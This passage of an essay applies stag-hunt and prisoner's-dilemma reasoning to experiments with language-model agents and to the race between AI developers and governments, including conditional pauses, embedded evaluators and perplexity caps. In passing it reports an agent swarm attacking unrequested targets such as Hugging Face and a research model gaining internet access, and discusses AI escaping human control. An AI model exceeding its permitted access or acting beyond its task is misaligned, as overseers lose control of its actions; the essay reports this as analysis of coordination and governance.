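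But the two sets of instructions differed in other ways. The first also included the question "Is it safe to cooperate?" That question is probably not the whole explanation, because groups that could see every message succeeded in 70 percent of rounds with what appears to be the same wording. The second set left out the number of players, which alone seems to have raised the success rate from 77 to 100 percent when every message was visible. An agent that reads "all 4 players" may think harder about what each of them could do than one that reads "all players".

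Agents can also be cautious because they were instructed to be. *LLMs as Policy-Agnostic Teammates* (2025), a paper on using language models in place of human teammates, gives an example in which the prompt adds the line "You are risk averse" and the agent answers "Hare".

Advice from other games can have a similar effect. Madmoun and Lahlou first had their agents play short games that rewarded defection, such as a three-round prisoner's dilemma. Another model, Claude Opus 4.1, wrote strategic lessons from each game, and the researchers added these to the agents' instructions. In the later game with a shared pot and punishment, these agents earned 27 percent less than agents with no such history. Agents that had played the same early games but received bland advice, such as to consider their options carefully, earned 19 percent more than those with no history. The lessons therefore lowered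 earnings, by leading agents to expect betrayal where cooperation could have earned them more. A language model can become this pessimistic after reading a few sentences, without the many failed hunts that a reinforcement learner needs.

### Differences between models

*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso 2026) tested 25 models from seven developers on 38 games, with neutral labels such as J and F for the actions. Two of the games were two-player stag hunts. In the first, each player got 4 if both hunted stag and 2 if both hunted hare. If only one hunted stag, that player got 0 and the other got 3. The critical belief was therefore two thirds. In the second game, the corresponding payoffs were 5, 3, 0 and 4, and the critical belief was three quarters.

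The models' coordination scores were similar, between 0.62 and 0.85. But this measure counts every round in which two players make the same choice, so two hare hunters score as well as two stag hunters. The measure also covers several other games. Similar scores therefore don't show that the models were equally willing to hunt stag.

Affonso found much larger differences in a separate set of ten games, mostly prisoner's dilemmas and games about contributing to a shared fund. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 71.5 percent of the time and GPT-5 Nano 1.5 percent. Cooperation also changed between model generations, falling from 50 percent for GPT-4o Mini to 6 percent for GPT-5 Mini, but rising from 8 percent for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 57 percent for Gemini 3 Flash. A firm that has learned to trust a partner's agent may have to rebuild that trust after the partner updates the agent.

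Some comparisons between models are less reliable than these. Most of the larger models played only against fixed strategies and only once in each setting, while the smaller ones also played one another. Part of the gap between a large and a small model may come from this difference in opponents. Also, a model that defects in a prisoner's dilemma may still cooperate in a stag hunt.

The last round of the repeated games is more informative about stag hunts. The players knew the game would end after round ten, so a player who cared only about its own points had no reason to cooperate in that round. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated 54 percent of the time in round nine and never in round ten. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57 percent of the time in round ten. Over the whole game, it cooperated 93 percent of the time after a partner had cooperated and less than 5 percent of the time after a partner had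 defected.

Someone who prefers to reciprocate would play this way, and two such players turn a single prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game. If Claude Opus 4.6 has this preference, two copies of it would need only assurance that the other will cooperate, while two copies of Gemini 3 Pro would need a penalty for defecting in the last round. But Affonso cannot rule out that the Claude models don't consider how the last round differs from the others.

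### Reasoning, recognition or habit

Apart from Affonso, the researchers in these experiments mostly called the game a stag hunt and the actions "stag" and "hare". Language models learn from text that contains many discussions of this game, so an agent could choose stag because books describe it as the better outcome, or hare because they describe it as the safer choice, without estimating what its partners will do.

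Liu and colleagues' results offer some evidence that the agents do more than recognise the game. They compared each choice with a simple rule, under which an agent uses the public reports to estimate how likely the others are to hunt stag, and hunts stag if the estimate is above the critical belief. The agents' choices matched the rule between 83 and 85 percent of the time, depending on how the rule used earlier reports. Llama-3.1-8B's choices matched it only about 62 percent of the time. But an agent that copied the majority would often match the rule too. Ilami and Heydari found that their agents did move towards the choices of the particular members they could see.

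A better test is to change the stakes and see whether the choices change. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) did this with a game about preventing a disaster. Six players start with 40 units each. In each of ten rounds, every player puts 0, 2 or 4 units into a shared pool. Everyone keeps what they have left if the pool reaches 120 units. Otherwise, everyone risks losing all of it, and the experimenters varied this risk from zero to 100 percent.

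Suppose each of the six players pays either 20, an equal share of the target, or nothing, so that the pool reaches its target only if all six pay. At a risk of 90 percent, a player who pays keeps 20 if everyone else pays and 2 on average if someone doesn't. A player who pays nothing keeps 4 on average. Paying is better if the chance that all five others will pay is above one in nine, which is about a 64 percent chance for each if they decide independently. At any risk below 50 percent, paying nothing is better even if all the others pay.

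Huynh and colleagues tested groups of identical agents based on GPT-5.6 Luna, Grok 4.20, Claude Haiku 4.5, Qwen3-235B and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. Four models paid about an equal share at every risk level above zero. Four also paid when the risk was zero, which left them with less money and helped no one. Several models could correctly identify which strategy earned more at a given risk but went on paying much the same amounts, so an agent's correct explanation of the game is poor evidence that it will act on it.

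The agents behaved much the same when neutral terms replaced words such as "disaster", so the wording did not explain their behavior. When the researchers told agents that only their own final cash payoff mattered, most models paid less at zero risk. But only GPT-5.6 Luna then paid little at low risk and its full share at high risk, as a player who weighed the stakes would.

This habit looks just like skilful cooperation when the risk is high and all the players are copies of the same model, but it fails when the partners are different. When grouped with five scripted players who never paid, no model made the best reply, which was to pay nothing. If a group that mixed two models had paid exactly its share until the last round, one agent that stopped paying then could leave the group short of the target.

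Operators who respond by copying whichever agent earns the most may make groups more likely to fail. Within any one group, the player who contributes least keeps the most, whether or not the group succeeds. In simulations based on the measured payoffs, copying among six agents favoured the model that contributed least, and groups then failed more often. In a population of 30 that formed new groups at random, copying favoured a model that contributed exactly its share when the risk was moderate or high. Operators should therefore compare agents across many groups.

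### Cooperative AI

Research on how AI systems can work together, and help people do so, is often called cooperative AI. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020), by Allan Dafoe and colleagues, sets out an agenda for the field and identifies four things that agents need: an understanding of one another, ways to communicate, ways to make credible commitments, and institutions such as shared rules and reputations. The experiments with language models have mostly tested communication, and El Mir and colleagues' results show why it needs support from the other three. Their agents could see which member had lied, but they had no way to hold it to its word or replace it.

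Software could provide a commitment by carrying out an assurance contract automatically. Suppose the four agents in the 10, 3, 0 hunt send their choices to a program they all trust. If all four choose stag, the program has them hunt stag; otherwise, it has them all hunt hare. Choosing stag then yields 10 or 3, so it never leaves an agent worse off than choosing hare. One member who always chose hare could still prevent the group from catching a stag, but the other three would get 3 each instead of nothing. The contract would not protect them if, as in Liu and colleagues' experiment, something else changed their actions after the program had accepted their choices.

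A task is also easier to protect if the group can complete it without one of its members. If any three of the four hunters could catch the stag, the three reliable hunters could ignore the liar. Each would need to be only about 55 percent sure that each of the other two would hunt stag.

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond et al., 2025) divides the ways that groups of AI agents can go wrong into miscoordination, conflict and collusion. A failed stag hunt is miscoordination, since the agents have compatible goals but still don't act together. In collusion, the agents coordinate successfully and benefit from it, but they harm outsiders, as when the pricing programs of rival shops all keep their prices high.

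## Whether the AI race is a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt

The companies that build AI agents, and the governments behind them, also have to guess what their rivals will do. Several are trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could do most or all human mental work, or superintelligence, which would far exceed people at nearly all of it. Many researchers fear that such a system could escape human control and cause a catastrophe for everyone. Rivals that share this fear might all prefer to hold back, but one that held back alone could lose the race and still suffer the catastrophe. Assurance that the others would hold back could be enough to stop them in a stag hunt, but not in a prisoner's dilemma.

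### The case for racing whatever the rival does

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an August 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, quotes two people who think rivals can't stop racing. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that any arms control agreement on superintelligence would be extremely unstable, because a country that broke it could gain a decisive and perhaps permanent lead. Hunter Ash argued in 2026 that nuclear deterrence is no model for such an agreement, because a country can build nuclear weapons and hold them for retaliation, while building a superintelligence is the same act as using it. A country that kept its promise not to build one would therefore have no way to retaliate. Ash concluded that deterrence would fail unless the probability of catastrophe were well above 50 percent.

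If they are right, the race is a prisoner's dilemma in which each country does better by racing no matter what the other does, even though both would prefer that neither raced.

### How the risk of catastrophe changes the game

The post models the race as a contest between two equal rivals. A side gains W if it wins with a system that stays under control, and loses W if its rival does. The winner loses control of its system with probability q, in which case both sides lose D. If both pause, each gets 0. If both race, each has an even chance of winning. The table gives one side's average payoffs when W is 10 and D is 90.

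| What happens | Your average payoff | If q is 5% | If q is 15% |
|---|---|---|---|
| R: both pause | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| T: you race, the rival pauses | (1 − q)W − qD | 5 | −5 |
| P: both race | −qD | −4.5 | −13.5 |
| S: you pause, the rival races | −(1 − q)W − qD | −14 | −22 |

When the risk is 5 percent, racing is better whatever the rival does, as Aschenbrenner and Ash say. When it is 15 percent, a country that races alone loses 5 on average, so it prefers to pause if its rival will. Pausing alone is still the worst outcome, so the game is a stag hunt. Racing takes the place of hunting hare: it is dangerous, but less bad than pausing alone.

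The game changes from a prisoner's dilemma to a stag hunt when R equals T, at q = W/(W + D). If catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, joint restraint becomes an equilibrium once the risk is above 10 percent. If it is 99 times as bad, the threshold is 1 percent. Ash's figure of 50 percent is correct only if catastrophe is no worse than winning is good. The post treats a ratio of nine as conservative, because a catastrophe would end human control of the future and probably kill everyone.

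One commenter replied that leaders may value winning more than this suggests. A superintelligence built soon might save them from ageing and death, and a leader who cared mostly about that could think W is nearly as large as D.

### How sure each side must be

Joint restraint can be an equilibrium and still be a bad bet. The post does not calculate how confident a country must be in its rival before it pauses, but its payoffs determine the answer. A country that wrongly pauses loses P − S, which is (1 − q)W. One that wrongly races loses R − T, which is qD − (1 − q)W. The critical belief is therefore

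p* = (1 − q)W / (qD)

Pausing is risk-dominant when this is below one half, which requires q > 2W/(2W + D). If catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, the threshold for q is about 18 percent.

| Risk of catastrophe | How sure a country must be that its rival will pause |
|---|---|
| 5% | No confidence is enough |
| 10% | 100% |
| 12% | 81% |
| 15% | 63% |
| 25% | 33% |
| 50% | 11% |

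Between 10 and 18 percent, both countries would do best to pause together, but a country that thinks its rival is as likely to race as to pause would do better to race. In laboratory experiments, people who faced similar odds often failed to cooperate.

Ash's worry about losing matters here too, because the cost of losing affects how much assurance a country needs. According to the post, that cost cannot turn this stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma, since it affects neither R nor T. If losing is three times as bad as winning is good, the critical belief at a 15 percent risk rises from 63 to 77 percent, and pausing becomes risk-dominant only at a risk of 25 percent.

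### Slowing down, and profits along the way

Governments may be choosing how fast to race rather than whether to race. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models a race to build AGI that one of two countries is certain to win. Each country either develops AGI at a baseline pace or accelerates by spending less on reducing risk. The winner gets A and the loser gets B. A country at the baseline pace has a chance x, below one half, of beating a rival that accelerates. If either country accelerates, both countries' payoffs fall by c.

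A country that accelerates while its rival doesn't raises its expected prize by (0.5 − x)(A − B). If this gain is larger than the shared cost c, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. If it is smaller, there are two equilibria, one where both keep the baseline pace and one where both accelerate. The critical belief, which the report does not give, is the gain divided by c, so restraint is risk-dominant when c is more than twice the gain. The same thresholds apply in the LessWrong model, where the expected cost of catastrophe is qD and the expected gain from racing alone is (1 − q)W.

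Money earned before AGI arrives can change this balance. Abraham and colleagues also consider a race that lasts many periods, in which countries choose a pace and keep to it. Suppose AGI has a 10 percent chance of arriving in each period, and the loss from accelerating exceeds the gain by 1 before these earnings are counted. A country that accelerates alone can still gain overall if it earns just 0.12 more in each period before AGI arrives, because it expects nine such periods. Ordinary profits could therefore keep countries racing even if both thought the final prize wasn't worth the risk.

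### When the rival is already racing

Tan (2025) makes the most pessimistic formal argument in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*. In the model, two countries decide when to deploy AGI. If the first system works, its owner gets the whole prize. If it fails, both countries suffer the same catastrophe, so waiting gives no protection. Because the catastrophe reduces the payoffs for coming first and second by the same amount, it cancels out when a country compares them.

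Suppose deployment costs 10 and has an 80 percent chance of working. Coming first is better than coming second if the prize is worth more than 12.5. But if catastrophe costs 1,000, deployment is worth the risk in itself only if the prize is worth more than 262.5. Tan calls the range between these two figures the "suicide region". If catastrophe costs 10,000, the upper figure rises to 2,512.5 but the lower one stays at 12.5, so a worse catastrophe widens the region without giving either country a reason to wait.

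The same cancellation occurs in the LessWrong model. If the rival is racing, a country gains (1 − q)W by racing too, however large D is. The size of the catastrophe matters only if the rival might pause, and Tan assumes the rival is racing. But a country that deploys in the suicide region expects a loss, so it would rather wait if it could count on its rival to wait too. Tan distinguishes this situation from the one Abraham and colleagues describe, in which countries choose before the race begins. The dispute is therefore much more about whether rivals can still stop together than about what they would gain by stopping.

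*Why I Think Pause is Impossible*, another post on the same forum, goes further and calls pausing a "robustly dominated strategy" no matter how dangerous superintelligence is. It argues partly that cooperation depends on the game continuing, and that the first superintelligence would end the game. This is a serious problem in a prisoner's dilemma, but cooperation in a stag hunt doesn't depend on later rounds.

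The post also relies on minimax regret, the rule of choosing the action whose largest possible regret is smallest. Your regret is the difference between what you got and the most you could have got, given what the rival did. According to the post, the worst regret from pausing is permanent subordination to a rival that cheated, while the worst from racing is getting caught and punished. A commenter objected that the racer might also lose control of its own system.

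Including that danger changes the result. With the payoffs in the first table and a risk of 15 percent, the most a country could regret is 8.5 if it pauses and 5 if it races, so the rule favours racing. At 25 percent, the figures are 7.5 and 15, and the rule favours pausing. The answer changes at 18 percent, where pausing also becomes risk-dominant, because both tests compare the possible regret from pausing with the possible regret from racing. The rule can justify racing at moderate risk, but it does not show that pausing is dominated. The post's other objection, that nobody could detect cheating, is a reason in either game to doubt that the rival will pause.

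### Unequal rivals

The United States and China may not be equally close to superintelligence. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models a race in which one country is ahead. A country that pauses moves more slowly but can still win, and it avoids the 15 percent risk of losing control that a racing country accepts. The table applies the paper's formulas to a contest in which the loser gets nothing and even a small lead matters a good deal. Harm from a catastrophe is given as a multiple of the value of a safe win.

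| Leader's chance of winning if both make the same choice | Joint restraint is an equilibrium if the harm is above | The leader pauses even if the rival races if the harm is above |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (no lead) | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| 73% | 2.8 | 4.3 |
| 88% | 3.6 | 1.4 |

Two evenly matched countries are in a stag hunt when the harm is between 1.6 and 8.9. Above 8.9, each pauses whatever the other does. When one country has an 88 percent chance of winning, there is no stag hunt at any level of harm. If the harm is between 1.4 and 3.6, the leader pauses and the other country races to overtake it, which Roussel and colleagues call subversion.

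According to an article in Lawfare, a truce makes more sense when the contest is closer, because it preserves the balance of power. The table partly supports this. A joint pause can hold with less fear of catastrophe when the rivals are equal than when they are unequal, but equal rivals must fear catastrophe more before either will pause without assurance that the other will too.

In the LessWrong model, by contrast, a country that pauses alone is certain to lose, however far ahead it was. At a risk of 15 percent, a country with a 75 percent chance of winning has to be 72 percent sure that its rival will pause, while the rival has to be only 46 percent sure. The leader needs more reassurance because it has more to give up. Which country needs more reassurance therefore depends on whether a leader that pauses can keep its lead.

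### Other systems and other rivals

The model so far assumes that only the winner's system could cause a catastrophe. Suppose instead that each racer's system has an independent 15 percent chance of escaping control, whether it wins or loses. If both countries race, the risk of catastrophe is then 28 percent. With W at 10 and D at 90, joining a rival in the race yields −25 on average, and staying out yields −22. A country now does better to pause even if its rival races, so it doesn't need assurance that the rival will pause too.

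With these payoffs, that happens whenever the risk from each system is above 11 percent. If a loser's uncontrolled system would cause a catastrophe only half the time, the threshold is 22 percent. The LessWrong author accepted in a reply to a commenter that pausing could be the only equilibrium over a wide range of risks if the losers' systems were dangerous. The danger a second racer adds may therefore matter as much as the danger from the first.

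Additional rivals make restraint harder in another way. If six developers all had to pause and the payoffs were otherwise the same, then at a 15 percent risk each would need to be 63 percent sure that all five others would pause. If the others decide independently, each developer would need to be 91 percent sure of each of them. Roussel and colleagues also expect that more players would leave less room for a moratorium.

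### Disagreement about the danger

All the equilibria above depend on the rivals agreeing about the risk. If one country puts it at 15 percent and the other at 5, the less worried country expects to gain by racing alone, so assurance won't stop it. The more worried country will then race too.

Merely suspecting that the rival is sceptical can have the same effect. A country that puts the risk at 15 percent has to be at least 63 percent sure that its rival will pause before it will pause too. If it thinks there is a 40 percent chance that the rival puts the risk at only 5 percent, it can be at most 60 percent sure, so it races even if the rival is equally worried. Abraham and colleagues therefore argue that any coordination mechanism has to rest on common knowledge of the risks.

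Greater fear can also encourage racing if each country thinks the other is the careless one. Tan calls this extra incentive a "saviour premium", and sees it in how the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have justified their own part in the race. In the LessWrong model, suppose a country at first puts the risk at 15 percent whoever wins. It then needs to be 63 percent confident that its rival will pause before it pauses itself. If it comes to think that the risk would be 30 percent with its rival's system, that threshold rises to 74 percent. If it thinks the risk would be 30 percent with its own system too, the threshold falls to 26 percent, so a warning about AI in general favours restraint.

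Writers who see the AI race between the United States and China as a stag hunt generally think the danger is large. Katzke and Futerman (2025), in *The Manhattan Trap*, call the race a trust dilemma, another name for a stag hunt. They argue that if superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage, a race to build it would raise the risks of war between great powers and of losing control of the AI. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, hold that mutual restraint is the rational choice for each country.

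Babic and Wong (2026), in *Countries must move beyond seeing AI as a race*, also describe a stag hunt, but their stag is avoiding military mistakes and sharing commercial gains. They base the comparison partly on many people being able to use the same AI model at once. This shows that both countries could benefit from AI, but not that either would hold back from building superintelligence if the other did. The two countries could be in a stag hunt over accidents and a prisoner's dilemma over superintelligence.

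In Time in 2023, Katja Grace, who studies the future of AI, questioned the comparison of AI development to an arms race, because the winner might be the AI itself. She compared developers to a crowd on thin ice with riches on the far shore, where one person sprints because he thinks he can do it more carefully than someone else. Grace (2026) adds in *AI as a Trojan horse race* that people can race without good reason. It isn't wise for a city to drag in a wooden horse that may be full of soldiers just because rival cities are doing so. That developers are racing now doesn't show whether they are in a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt, since players who distrust each other would race in a stag hunt too.

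Leaders' beliefs about the risk are hard to establish. According to the LessWrong post, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk of xAI have put the probability of catastrophe at 10 percent or more. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has given no figure but called it definitely above zero and probably not negligible, while Sam Altman of OpenAI has said only that it isn't zero. The post concludes that cooperation with China should be possible given these leaders' own views of the risk. But if catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, a 10 percent risk only brings the race to the border of a stag hunt, where a country would need complete confidence in its rival before cooperating. Researchers disagree about whether the risk is that high. Roussel and colleagues cite a survey of more than 2,700 researchers in which between 38 and 51 percent saw at least a 10 percent chance of an outcome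 as bad as human extinction.

Governments' views are less clear still. An article published by the Lowy Institute holds that Washington and Beijing both understand that the technology is unsafe, but race because they fear each other more. *The Selfish Moratorium*, an essay from the Chair Ethics and AI at KU Leuven based on Roussel and colleagues' paper, instead infers from current investment and rhetoric that the major powers still expect more benefit than harm from racing. Both accounts fit what the two governments do, but assurance would help only if the first is right.

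Roussel and colleagues think governments are becoming more worried, and cite opinion polls, new safety institutes and President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. But polls are weak evidence of how a government weighs risk against military advantage, and President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

One reader of the Leuven essay doubted that China is racing for superintelligence, and cited policy documents that put more weight on spreading cheap AI through industry. If that is correct, China has in effect already paused. With equal stakes and a 15 percent risk, the United States would then do better to pause too, but only if it could be reasonably sure that China would not start racing.

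## Conditional pauses and verification among AI developers

During 2026, leading AI developers said publicly that competition made it hard for any of them to slow down alone, and they began looking for ways to reassure one another. Rivals have more reason to rely on a step meant to reassure them if a careless developer would lose a lot by taking it and if people outside the company can check it.

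### What the employees asked for

*Pacing the Frontier* was signed by 1,171 employees of leading AI companies in July 2026. They warned that the companies could be close to automating AI research, and that progress might then outpace people's ability to understand or control the systems. They wrote that each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools needed for a deliberate slowdown, but did not ask anyone to pause.

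The statement is talk, since nobody who signed it promised to do anything. But the signers included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and each of them can see that the others signed it too. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, signed partly because the statement "helps establish common knowledge about the possible need for coordination mechanisms". He also wanted companies to start designing these mechanisms before the government got involved. The signers now have common knowledge that the mechanisms may be needed, but they still don't know whether any company would stop if the others did.

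### Anthropic's steps

In September, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called on the industry to improve its models more slowly, because AI was increasingly helping to build the next generation of AI and because a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked targets nobody had asked them to, including the AI platform Hugging Face. He proposed that companies admit outside evaluators, that companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress, and that democratic governments seek agreement with authoritarian ones. By that evening, according to Parekh (2026), in *‘All Together Now’ in AI*, the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind had publicly agreed. Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, had dissented two days earlier.

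These endorsements were also talk. The only step Anthropic committed to regardless of what its rivals did was to give outside evaluators continuing access, much like an employee's, to the training process as well as finished models. It has since begun working with such evaluators. This access makes a promise to pause checkable, because people inside a company can see whether it is training a model it said it would not train.

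Amodei compares the evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects that bank supervisors have an effect only because the government can impose serious penalties. Karpf is right if AI developers are in a prisoner's dilemma, but in a stag hunt the evaluators' assurance can be enough without penalties. The rivals have to learn what the evaluators find, however. They also need evaluators of their own, because Anthropic's openness can reassure OpenAI but doesn't show Anthropic what OpenAI is doing.

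On 30 November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined a law that would require risk assessments, testing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and ways to pace development as a whole. It also announced steps that Anthropic would take by itself. *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026) reports that the company delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, to January. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to help improve later ones, though Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days.

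Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) that Anthropic's six-week pretraining delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though he thinks this is a slight underestimate. Anthropic's other research continues during the delay.

The 14-day wait would have a larger effect if Anthropic applied it to every new model. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same group's model of AI progress to estimate how much such waits would delay superintelligence. The table combines their results with Lifland's.

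| Wait before a new model may help with AI research | Delay until AI fully automates AI research | Delay until AI can do nearly all white-collar work | Delay until superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 days | – | – | 126 days |
| 60 to 90 days | about 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | – |

Waiting has a limited effect because researchers keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. In September, Amodei hoped that slowing down might gain an extra year or two for safety research. By these estimates, even the wait he proposes for the law would gain much less time than that.

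Both steps go beyond words, but a developer that cared nothing for safety could copy them and lose little. By Kydd's reasoning about reassurance between states, they are therefore weak evidence of good intentions. Anthropic's share price was up about 8 percent in early trading after the news, so investors don't seem to have expected a serious loss. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. That may cost it more revenue, but it can still use those models itself. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares Anthropic to a driver who slows from 90 kilometres an hour to 85 in thick fog near the Grand Canyon.

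Lifland views the 14-day wait more favorably, because he thinks it is useful as practice. A company that has kept to a short wait will have a better idea of how to keep to a long one, and evaluators will know what to look for.

### OpenAI's proposal for shared limits

Also on 30 November, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman proposed in *People must remain in control of the future* that AI developers agree on limits to how far superintelligence may exceed human ability. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved, but a developer would have to show that it had enough safeguards before passing each one. They argued that the rules must be shared so that cautious companies don't get left behind, which is similar to the reasoning of a hunter who is willing to stay at his post if the others stay at theirs.

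Altman and Brockman's proposal is so far only an invitation to make a conditional pledge. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they do not say where the first limit should be, who would check that developers keep to it, or what would happen to any that didn't.

They do suggest a yardstick, perplexity, which OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had put forward on 22 November. A pretrained model assigns a probability to every possible next fragment of a text. Perplexity measures how uncertain the model is on average, so a better model has a lower perplexity. Researchers usually report its logarithm, called the loss. According to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), OpenAI's loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and about 0.76 when its models began to solve open problems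 in mathematics. If these are natural logarithms, the first model was as uncertain as someone choosing among 2.7 equally likely fragments, and the later ones as someone choosing among 2.1. Pachocki wants developers to agree not to cross a given limit until people's ability to understand and monitor AI has reached a specific milestone.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss an excellent research tool but a flawed basis for a limit, because it does not reflect the reinforcement learning that follows pretraining. Drawing on Kaplan's figures, the Rupture Brief gives the example of two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1, which have almost the same loss but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's index of capability. Kaplan fears that if developers capped only pretraining, they would do more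 reinforcement learning instead, which might be more dangerous.

In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimates how much a cap on perplexity would slow AI progress. Among downloadable models with equally good pretraining, as measured by perplexity, capability still rose about 52 percent as fast as it did among the best downloadable models overall. If the same holds for the leading companies, a cap could at most roughly halve the speed of progress. Ivanov is not sure that it does, particularly if the cap led companies to put more effort into the stages after pretraining.

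Developers could also evade the limit on pre-training perplexity. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) suggest in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* that a company could build a highly capable model that never uses the letter "Z". Such a model would treat every word containing the letter as impossible, so it would score badly on ordinary text and stay within the limit. They still think the proposal would do some good as one measure among several.

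Kaplan's most serious objection for assurance is that the companies' figures are not comparable. OpenAI and Anthropic each measure perplexity on their own unpublished code, so neither can repeat the other's test. Evaluators embedded in both companies could run the same secret test on all their models. Kaplan's reply raises the idea of embedded evaluators, but neither OpenAI essay mentions outside checks.

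The exchange of figures may have built more trust than the proposal itself. Pachocki admitted that publishing the figures "gives competitors a clearer picture of where we stand" (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*), so the signal meant giving up a small advantage. Twelve days later, Kaplan published Anthropic's figures in return. This is the step-by-step approach that Jervis recommended to distrustful states. But the figures showed only how capable the companies' models are, not whether either company would hold back.

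According to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), OpenAI also paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. Altman and Brockman say the pause had "a real competitive cost". A careless developer would be less willing to copy such a pause than to publish a graph. But the pause followed an incident with one of OpenAI's own models, so it is better evidence that the company will stop when its systems misbehave than that it would stop because a rival had stopped.

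Pachocki went further in an interview that MIT Technology Review published on 7 December. "We must establish a stopping point," he said, according to The Rupture Brief.

### Whether a worried company should stop alone

None of these steps stopped development for long. In November, several writers argued about whether a company that fears disaster should stop. The blogger Scott Alexander had criticised this idea in *Against SURA* ("stop unilaterally, raise awareness"). According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, Alexander would most like a global pause, which he calls Plan A, but thinks it probably won't happen. Under his fallback, Plan C, the companies that take safety most seriously stay ahead and use their lead to make AI safer. If they stop while others race, he argues, they lose that lead, and the safety-minded employees who resign can no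 longer influence anything.

The economics blogger Nicholas Decker agrees in *Three Points About AI Safety* (2026). He argues that safety measures take money and time that only a company with a lead can spare. If the leaders paused, he says, the companies behind would catch up, and everyone would take more risks. Mechanize, an AI company, sponsored Decker's post, though he says his views are independent of it. In terms of the stag hunt, Alexander and Decker are warning about S, the payoff for cooperating alone.

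Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, replies in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026) that Plan C amounts to racing. Its supporters think that powerful AI is dangerous and that they are the good guys, so they conclude that they should build it first. If several companies reason this way, each speeds up because of the others. *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026) quotes Alexander's answer that his second choice, after a pause by everyone, is for the most safety-minded companies to arrange a pause among themselves. He and his critics therefore both prefer joint restraint but disagree about what to do while nobody has arranged it.

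Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, thinks Alexander attacked only the weakest version of a unilateral pause. *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving, 2026) defends a version in which a leading company stops frontier training and moves the staff to safety research and products instead of dismissing them. If other companies don't follow, the company resumes training.

You risk far less with a pause you can end than with one you can't. In a race between two equal rivals with a 15 percent risk of catastrophe, where catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, each side gets 0 if both pause and −13.5 on average if both race. A side that pauses while the other races loses a further 8.5. Suppose the rival will race unless it sees you pause first, and a failed pause lasting a tenth of the race loses you a tenth of the 8.5, or 0.85. If r is the chance that your pause persuades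 the rival to stop, pausing is worth trying when 13.5r is greater than 0.85(1 − r), or when r is above about 6 percent. Stopping for good without seeing what the rival does makes sense only if you are at least 63 percent sure the rival will stop too.

The loss from a short pause may not be proportional to its length, however. If AI speeds up AI research, a company that stops for a few months may fall behind by much more than a few months. If the loss were half of the 8.5, r would have to be above 24 percent. Alexander's case is therefore strongest where small leads grow quickly and a pause has little influence on rivals.

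Mowshowitz takes a position between the two. He thinks that anyone building something that might kill everyone needs a very good reason not to stop. He agrees with Alexander that a global pause would be best and that the world may well have to manage without one. Even then, he tentatively expects reasonable calls to stop to help on balance, though he accepts that extreme ones could make things worse. He also argues that resigning in protest raises awareness.

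### Conditional promises and plain pauses

Irving argues that companies would find it no easier to promise to pause if their rivals do than to pause unilaterally, even though the conditional promise seems less risky. Managers would have to decide from ambiguous evidence whether the others had really stopped, or would stop, and he thinks companies tend not to act on such evidence. A company that pauses unilaterally can define the pause to suit its own teams and doesn't have to wait for anyone.

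A simple case supports Irving. Suppose that OpenAI and Anthropic each promise to pause as soon as the other has paused. Each sees that the other is still training, so neither pauses, though both have kept their promises. The promises need a condition that both companies can meet at once, such as that both have signed and an agreed date has arrived. An assurance contract does this by having someone count the signatures. Unlike pausing alone, though, this requires the companies to coordinate, and Amodei notes that some useful forms of coordination are legally difficult and will need the government's support.

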